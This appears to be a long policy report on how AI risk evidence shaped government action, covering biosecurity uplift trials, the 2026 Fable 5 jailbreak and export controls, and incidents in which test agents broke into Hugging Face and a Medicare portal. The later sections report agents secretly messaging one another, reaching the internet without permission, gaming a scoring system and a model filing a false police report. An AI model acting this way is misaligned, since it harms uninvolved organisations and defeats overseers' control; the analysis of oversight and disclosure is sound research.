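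The plans made with chatbots were not significantly more viable than those made without them. Some chatbot answers were troubling, but they mostly matched what was on the internet. The result is useful evidence about the chatbots of summer 2023, but not strong evidence that they made no difference. In a simple comparison of four teams with eight, chatbots would have had to raise scores by nearly two standard deviations for RAND to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the teams' skills probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot, and that their study did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

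Seven weeks earlier, Casagrande, whose firm worked with RAND on the study, had told the Senate forum that teams with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, but not the scientific side. He called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams. The difference may have disappeared in the final analysis, or the combined score may have hidden it. Either way, a senator who had only his statement would have come away with a more worrying result than the one RAND published.

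RAND's publicity made the result sound more reassuring than it was. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack, and objects that the study covered only planning. An attacker with a plan still has to do the laboratory work.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested the laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff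 who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it is less reliable than a comparison of all participants because access to a chatbot may have affected who kept attending. For the main outcome, the chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbots' true effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

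Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, too few to show whether chatbots helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots also got further, leading the other group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

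The chatbots often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners could not recognise the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Mid-2025 chatbots probably did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It is still unclear whether they gave a few people a useful advantage.

Several features of the trial limit how officials can use it. The developers had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, so the result is closer to a pre-mitigation test than to what a customer could get. Participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication, though Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design. The models were more than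 half a year old when the paper came out. The researchers warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

A trial of beginners also leaves out more skilled attackers. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the greater danger comes from people with some training, who might need help with only a few steps.

### Whether reassuring results got as much attention

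Nobody seems to have counted the news stories about each finding, so the evidence is anecdotal. Bloomberg's podcast about the test tubes came out six months after RAND's report. The presenter asked Griffin what a chatbot offers that a search engine doesn't. RAND had tested that question, but the podcast did not mention its study, though it did quote critics of AI "doomerism". The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* came from someone who had shared the earlier, more alarming claims in a newsletter and felt obliged to "boost this negative result". In 2026 another post, *How to solve AI biosecurity*, still opened with the man and his black box.

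The reassuring results did reach specialists who advise governments, but officials probably never began retelling them to one another. RAND promoted its study in its own newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). In August 2024, the think tank CNAS (2024) wrote that AI's current help to attackers "remains marginal", but warned that this could soon change.

The influence of a null result is also harder to trace. An official who reads RAND's report and decides against a new restriction has acted on it, but no order or press release records the decision. The five levels of uptake won't count that decision, so they make alarming findings look more influential than reassuring ones.

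### The flaw in DNA screening

In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could design dangerous proteins that DNA manufacturers' screening systems failed to detect, as Nabi recounts in *Biodefense blind spot*. The tools were open-source, and the team then helped fix the screening systems, according to The Washington Times (2025). The researchers warned screening providers privately and published in *Science* only after a patch was available. They put the most sensitive details under tiered access, which requires applicants to show who they are and why they need the material.

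This was coordinated disclosure like that used by Buolamwini and Gebru for face-analysis software, but with more of the details held back. It led to a repair without a law or a public scandal. Conditions were favourable, though, because the DNA suppliers concerned already screened their orders and needed only better software.

Researchers could repair the screening software, but a patch has no effect at suppliers that don't screen, and only a government can require every supplier to use the software. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes current screening as uneven across the industry and predicts that systems that check orders against a list of known threats will miss more AI-designed threats over time. It recommends that the White House plan a standard screening system that uses AI.

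### The missing baseline and the cost of waiting

Critics of the early warnings have a strong point about what people could already do without AI. CSET argues that even people without expertise can already cause biological harm without it. Casagrande conceded in writing to the Senate forum that his own tests could not show whether a chatbot was any better than a search engine "or even a library". But officials had seen the test tubes eight months earlier, and there is no public record of whether he also explained this limitation at the White House. Overreacting could also hold back useful research. Bloomberg reported that 174 academics had signed a letter arguing that the benefits of AI in their research far outweigh the potential for harm.

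The best reply is that a government waiting for a conclusive trial will get an answer about old models. The RAND and Hong studies both described models that companies had since replaced. Casagrande reasoned that his team would have found little risk if it had run its tests a year earlier, and that if it had waited another year, models that could truly help an attacker might already have been on the market. An expert quoted in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) accepts that many barriers to a biological weapon remain, but asks how likely it is that nobody will overcome them in the next five years.

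Casagrande expected the next year's models to stop making the errors that undermined scientific planning, but the chatbots in Hong's trial were still making serious ones in 2025. Developers' own assessments moved closer to his view. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that a review by researchers from several institutions found no immediate risk in December 2024. By April 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its "high" risk level. In May Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance 2.53-fold in a trial about acquiring biological weapons, and the company adopted stricter safeguards as a result. These were companies' tests of their own products, and a better plan does not show that someone could produce a weapon. But Anthropic's trial included the comparison that the 2023 tests lacked.

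This is the dispute between Bommasani's and Casper's groups applied to one danger, but the case for screening DNA orders doesn't depend on which side is right. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) argue for concern about AI in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*. CSET stresses the risk that exists without AI, but it too gives DNA screening as an example of a worthwhile safeguard. Two presidents who disagreed about most AI regulation both ordered screening for federally funded research, but by August 2026 it was held up by an overdue policy document.

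## Two US government responses to Anthropic's models in 2026

Six months passed between the test-tube briefing and President Biden's executive order on AI. In 2026, the US government twice responded to a finding about an Anthropic model within about a day. In April, financial officials warned the heads of large American banks about a model that was good at finding software flaws. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two newer models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Both responses were about the danger of hacking, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a leading role in each. These similarities make it easier to examine why the second response was so much harsher.

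### April: a warning to the banks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It claimed that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model*. Anthropic also said the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, Fox News reports. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers could use them. The programme began with 12 partners, and Anthropic soon added about 40 American software companies (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

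- 7 April: On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), met bank chiefs at the Treasury.
- 8 April: A federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's plea against the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.
- 13 April: UK AISI published its own test of the model.
- Mid-April: The Treasury was trying to get access to the model for itself.
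- May: UK AISI reported that a rival model had matched Mythos Preview's April result.
- 15 July: Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told the Senate that he was still asking for access for the Fed.

Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The chief executives of Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America were among those who attended. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting, so officials could gather them easily. Bessent later described the meeting with the bank executives as "less dramatic" than it had seemed, in Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*.

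Anthropic's findings almost certainly prompted this meeting, because it was about Mythos and took place on the day of the announcement. The press reported the meeting two days later. Officials had probably heard about the model before the public did, since a source close to Anthropic told Fox News that the company had briefed senior members of the government. A finding can therefore lead to an official response without press coverage.

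*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026), published by Semafor, reported that warnings about the Fed's payment rails, the systems that move money between banks, helped draw Bessent into AI policy. Banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money. The warnings had what Cash and colleagues call salience, because such an outage is a problem for the treasury secretary, unlike a browser flaw, which is a matter for engineers. It is unclear whether the banks' warnings began before Mythos or in response to it.

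Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, does not usually deal with AI policy day to day, but she was receptive to Bessent's concerns about the financial sector, and this helped reopen communication with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

The institutions that gave the warning had to rely on other people's tests. The Treasury was still seeking access to Mythos a week after the meeting, according to Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model*. The Fed had no access for at least three months, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a copy of a CNBC article. Warsh told senators that the Fed did not decide who got access. By then Anthropic had added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to Glasswing, and other institutions had begun to fix their flaws. The right officials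 can evidently receive a warning long before they have the means to act on it in their own offices.

### UK AISI's test and the sceptics

UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, according to The New York Times. The institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* six days after the announcement. The most important test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to complete takeover, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

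Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's evaluation found that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. The test therefore doesn't show how the model would do against a well-defended bank.

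Sceptics thought Mythos Preview was closer to the general trend than the alarm suggested. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be* reports that it solved more than 85% of easier, self-contained exercises, a result broadly comparable with those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics also argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe.

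UK AISI's later results partly support them. In May, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as Mythos Preview in April. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to rank the models, as the earlier worked example showed. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

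The sceptics have a good case that Anthropic's lead was short. UK AISI had called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. But a short lead doesn't make the warning to the banks a mistake, because banks have more reason to fix their software quickly if several companies can build such a model. The lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence against the warning, which may have prompted some of the repairs that prevented one. The sceptics' point matters more for the government's decision two months later to restrict Anthropic's models and leave its competitors' on sale.

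The British test can't have prompted the bank meeting, because its results came out six days later. It did provide a check on Anthropic's claims by a body that wasn't selling the model, and security experts cited it widely, according to The New York Times. UK AISI has no regulatory power, so others had to act on its results. It is much better funded than CAISI, its American counterpart. The British government has backed UK AISI with £360 million over more than one year, while CAISI will receive about $10 million this year.

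### June: an order three days after launch

Relations between Anthropic and the administration got worse again before the next launch. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and officials approved it. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Their source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

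Officials were also arguing among themselves. Bessent thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). After several delays, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to voluntarily give the government early access to advanced models.

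- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners.
- 11 June: Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.
- 12 June: Senior officials met in the morning and spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the afternoon. The export-control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by 10 pm.
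- 14 June: Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks, which ended two days later without an agreement.
- 26 June: The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 went back on general sale.

### How the finding reached the White House

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic promptly. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that on 11 June Jassy had a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned what his team had found, and the officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those of other companies.

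A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that the company was instead responding to a government request for feedback. Amazon says that governments often seek its advice on security risks, but it won't discuss the details. Both accounts can be true if officials had asked for comments and Jassy gave his on an unrelated call. But the difference matters for judging the finding's influence. If officials had asked for problems with the model, they were already considering whether to act, and Amazon may have supplied a justification. If Jassy raised the matter unprompted, the finding is more likely to have changed their minds.

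Jassy was an unusually persuasive messenger. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and his warning could damage that investment, so officials had less reason to suspect him of exaggerating than they would a competitor. He could also reach the treasury secretary in an afternoon, which few testers can do. In the same week, an AI researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, and nothing suggests that the claim led to a meeting at the White House. The researcher's finding differed from Amazon's, so comparing the two cases can't show how much of the difference in response was due to the messenger.

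The finding also took a much shorter route than most red-team results do. It passed from Amazon's testers to their chief executive and then to a cabinet member, without a published report, a press office or a journalist in between. Because this happened so quickly, nobody outside the discussions could compare Amazon's result with results from other models before the government acted on it.

### The government's reasons

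Officials feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach the underlying model's hacking abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said the jailbreak gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, had looked at Amazon's findings and that the administration felt it had "proof".

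The NSA was qualified to judge the findings, but it was not neutral. It had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the Washington Post reporting in Herrera and Nolan's article. An agency that already wants a restriction may examine the evidence for it less critically. The NSA's view would still be good evidence if the agency had tested the jailbreak on other models, but its analysis is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

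One official told Axios that the government restricted only Anthropic because no other model on the market exceeded the capability level of Mythos, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). UK AISI's May results make the claim about rivals debatable, since GPT-5.5 had equalled the April version of Mythos Preview on one attack. But Mythos had improved since then, and the government may have had better information.

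Other motives came out in the following days. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations. Some officials also resented that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the government to set up the review body planned in the June executive order. One told Axios, "They screwed us", according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

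The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that the government then acted reluctantly. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a security threat. A person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and were speaking to him within 75 minutes. The directive came about four hours after that. These accounts may be compatible, since a 90-minute deadline could have followed a longer series of calls. Still, four hours is not long to investigate and repair a flaw.

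### Anthropic's reply and the missing comparison

On the night of the order, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special, because the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and previously known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later published its own comparison, in which many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, at least eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

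The company also said its safeguards had blocked such harmless work because it sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Suppose the bakery's filter blocks every message about flour because a few will be attempts to get the secret recipe. A customer who gets the chatbot to recommend a flour for pizza has bypassed the filter but learned nothing secret. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as a bypass of this kind.

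This is a strong argument about what the jailbreak produced, because the uplift was close to zero if any customer could get the same result from a cheaper model. It is a weaker argument about what the jailbreak could have produced, because the same trick might also work on more harmful requests, and one harmless answer doesn't settle whether it would. Because the flaws were already known, the test also provides little evidence about the skill officials feared most, finding unknown flaws. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work before the launch.

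The government and the company were therefore using different baselines. Officials compared Fable 5's underlying model with its rivals, which is close to a pre-mitigation comparison. Anthropic compared the answers Amazon had obtained with the answers rivals would give, which is a post-mitigation one. Both comparisons are relevant, and each side could be right about its own. To connect them, someone would have to apply the same jailbreak to much harder targets and count how often Fable 5 did something no other available model could do. No public source reports such a test.

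The published comparison comes entirely from Anthropic, which had strong reasons to make the jailbreak look trivial because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its newest products were offline. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, offers some outside support. She told Techzine that she was the only external expert to have read the report behind the ban, and that it did not describe a jailbreak. In her view, the model had done defensive work that security staff do every day. She also helped renegotiate an international agreement on export controls between 2013 and 2017, which gained exemptions for defensive security work.

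It was a jailbreak in the usual sense, because Anthropic admits that it set its safeguards to block the behaviour. Moussouris is actually disputing that the behaviour was dangerous, and her view is consistent with Anthropic's test results.

More than 100 security experts and technology executives also asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the ban took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models with freely available weights were only months behind. The signatories included Alex Stamos and Rachel Tobac, both well known in computer security.

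The signatories understand hacking tools better than most officials do, and their argument about defenders doesn't depend on the details of the Amazon report. But if Moussouris was the only outsider who had read the report, the other signatories could not judge its specific finding. Many signatories also work for companies that use such models or sell security products. The controls stayed in force for about two more weeks after the letter, and there is no sign that it ended them.

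### Export control as the available power

The legal power the administration used shaped the June response as much as the finding did. The administration first tried to persuade Anthropic to act voluntarily. When that failed, it used the Commerce Secretary's existing power to require export licences. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it blocked access for everyone.

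Export controls did not fit the problem well. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom export controls do not formally restrict. The order protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic had no way to apply it selectively. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the powers it relied on were never meant for AI models that the public uses over the internet. Officials who want to stop a product quickly tend to use whatever power is available, even one designed for something else.

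Bessent and Powell needed no such power in April. Banks already had a strong interest in protecting themselves, so a warning was enough. There was also no product to withdraw, because Anthropic had limited access to Mythos Preview before the meeting. The simplest explanation for the different responses may be that the government could leave a restricted model alone, but intervened when a version of a similar model went on general sale.

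OpenAI's experience supports that explanation. According to Gold, the White House also asked OpenAI in June to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The Pentagon had not labelled OpenAI a supply chain risk, so the government's concern about powerful models seems to have extended beyond a company it disliked. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own launch. The difference could be due to timing, since delaying a product is less disruptive than recalling it, or to the government's worse relationship with Anthropic.

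### How access returned

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations and wrote of "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. These organisations included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Four days later, Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it no longer needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 or to give foreign nationals access to them (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

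Under the letter's conditions, Anthropic agreed to do more to find and fix security risks, work with the government on security procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help them, and provide computing power for their research.

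Anthropic had already trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique. The new classifier also refuses harmless programming requests more often, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. If the original finding was as trivial as Anthropic maintains, the change made the product worse for legitimate users and barely hindered attackers. If the technique could have led to something worse, blocking it may have justified the extra refusals.

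According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at one stage insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can provide. The final settlement required only a fix for one technique and a set of promises. Officials may have learned during the talks that the original demand was impossible, or may have cared more about the promises. Early access had been voluntary under the June executive order, but Anthropic now had a strong reason to provide it because the government could restore the controls.

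### Comparing the two decisions

| | April: Mythos Preview | June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Anthropic, about its own model | Amazon's chief executive, about a model his company had invested in |
| Independent check | UK AISI, published six days after the bank meeting | NSA, before the order but unpublished |
| Baseline | UK AISI's results for other models | Anthropic's own comparison, published after the order |
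| Lever | An invitation to a meeting | Export controls |
| Who had to act | Banks, to protect their own systems | Anthropic, by withdrawing its newest products |
| Quarrel with the administration | In court over the Pentagon's decision | Still in court, with new disputes over partners and the launch |

Officials did not wait for a published independent test in either case. In April they acted on a developer's claims about its own product, although a developer can gain publicity from an alarming result. In June they acted on a private warning. Casper and colleagues might approve of the April bank meeting, since issuing a warning commits the government to very little and produces useful precautions. The June order is harder to defend this way, because withdrawing a product is much more drastic than issuing a warning. By Bommasani and colleagues' standard, officials should have established the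 marginal risk before ordering the withdrawal.

In the case with the better test, the government's response was also milder. UK AISI reported how many attempts it made, compared the model with others and published the results, while the evidence behind the export controls stayed private. The export controls show that a government can take a very strong measure on evidence that no outsider could assess, but two cases are too few to show that weak evidence leads to harsh decisions.

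The evidence that the quarrel led to the June order is mixed. Officials told reporters that they felt betrayed, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering long before Fable 5 existed. But Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. That dispute was already under way in April, when the Treasury took Anthropic's warning seriously and then tried to get the model. In June, Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision, but Bessent's worries had helped to reopen communication with the company in spring, so it seems unlikely that he was merely waiting for an excuse. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the same administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

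The quarrel may have made officials less willing to believe Anthropic. Amodei told them the jailbreak was narrow, a technical claim they could have checked. After the dispute over the list of partners, they may have been unwilling to give him time, as Cash and colleagues' theory would predict.

### What outsiders cannot check

Amazon's report would show how far the technique reached and whether the researchers tried it on other models. The NSA's analysis would show whether officials asked about those models before acting. Intelligence about Chinese use of the jailbreak could justify a much faster response than the public evidence does, or it could be a guess. Without these documents, outsiders can judge Anthropic's reply but not the full case against the company.

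We also cannot tell what would have happened if Jassy had not mentioned the jailbreak. The order came one day after his call, and officials named the jailbreak as their reason, so the finding probably determined the timing. But the NSA already wanted export controls, and the government soon asked OpenAI to limit a model without publicly citing a jailbreak. Some restriction on Fable 5 might have followed anyway. Drafts of the directive would be especially informative, because one dated before 11 June would mean that Amazon's finding had sped up a decision already in preparation.

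In the April case, the cause of the meeting is fairly clear, but its effects are not. No public record shows which flaws the banks fixed because of the warning, or how many they would have fixed without it. JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive could not attend, already had access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing. Comparing banks that had the model with banks that had only the warning could separate the value of the tool from the value of the warning, but the banks would have to disclose their repairs.

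## Tests that reached real organisations in summer 2026

There is no public evidence that the jailbreak behind the June order on Fable 5 harmed anyone. A month later, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed more cases in which models under test had entered other people's systems. These cases raise the question of whether harm to an outside party changes decisions more than a laboratory result does.

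Unlike ordinary red-team results, these were accidental. OpenAI set out to measure how well its models could hack, and also learned that they would attack an uninvolved company to do better on the test.

### How the Hugging Face attack became public

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks using software tools) had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that the agent was its own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. It realised the agent was its own on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

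In late May, about eight weeks before the disclosure, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed one route, rebuilt the affected software and let the tests resume. The staff leading that work did not know about the messages, so they treated a problem with the models' behaviour as an ordinary security fault.

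The account OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July was broadly right but left out a good deal. A week later, the company added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. On 5 August, it described the agents' message board at the Black Hat security conference. On 26 August, it admitted that staff had failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

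Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends this kind of gradual correction. It argues that dating each change lets readers see what a company knew and when, and that the real failure would be to change the story silently. This is a good defence of a quick, partial announcement, but it works less well for the events of late May, which some OpenAI staff already knew about when the company published its first account.

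| Disclosure | Delay | Missing from the first account | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Three days after the intrusion ended | Whose agents were responsible | Forensic specialists |
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, 21 July | One day after making the connection, eight weeks after the first warning sign | The message board, four other accounts, missed warnings | CrowdStrike, a security company, and two research groups |
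| Anthropic on three organisations, 30 July | Three months or more after the earliest test | A separate July incident, which Anthropic disclosed in October | No published review identified |
| OpenAI to the Australian government, 10 September | At least 29 days after OpenAI logged the breach | No major omission known | The affected agency confirmed the flaw |

Anadolu Agency reports that Anthropic's cases came from badly configured tests dating back to April. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the company also revealed in October that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide in July. Infobae adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have both used METR, a research group that tests AI agents, to analyse incidents.

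### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the Hugging Face attack. Their 91-page analysis came out the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

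OpenAI first said the models were looking for answers to the test, but the reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. An official who had read only the July announcement would not have known this or how many agents took part.

OpenAI set the limits of the review. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. These limits excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR (2026) stated that, apart from any removals the reviewers noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

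A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accuses OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent review. The reader wants investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggests requiring this by law if companies won't agree.

The criticism is fair, because the review could not establish when OpenAI knew, which is what would matter most to a regulator. But METR took no payment from OpenAI, and it published the terms of its access. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports seldom explain such terms. Readers can therefore see which of OpenAI's claims the review supports.

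### What the delay over Medicare cost

In June an OpenAI agent given a task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that, according to documents released in parliament, news of the breach spread slowly.

- **19 June:** The agent enters the portal and retrieves some non-public data.
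- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach during a review of old test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the flaw.
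- **19 September:** By now, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The delay still created a risk, because the flaw let an outsider run instructions on the server without an account or password. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least 29 days before the people who could fix it did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

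Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts before telling anyone, but he concluded that it is "better to inform even with partial information". A company has reason to avoid false alarms, particularly when it is searching billions of runs. But Services Australia needed only a description of the flaw to start checking, and OpenAI had told the public about Hugging Face within a day, while its investigation continued.

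The choice of recipient also caused delay. Amazon's chief executive took the June jailbreak to the US treasury secretary, while OpenAI sent news of an actual breach to a public inbox. Calling the national cyber security office at the same time might have saved most of those nine days. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to use all the right channels. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

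Much of the political anger was about OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed deep disappointment at it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Emails and texts from before the announcement show government staff worrying that OpenAI, which had left them little time to prepare, would publicise the breach before ministers were ready.

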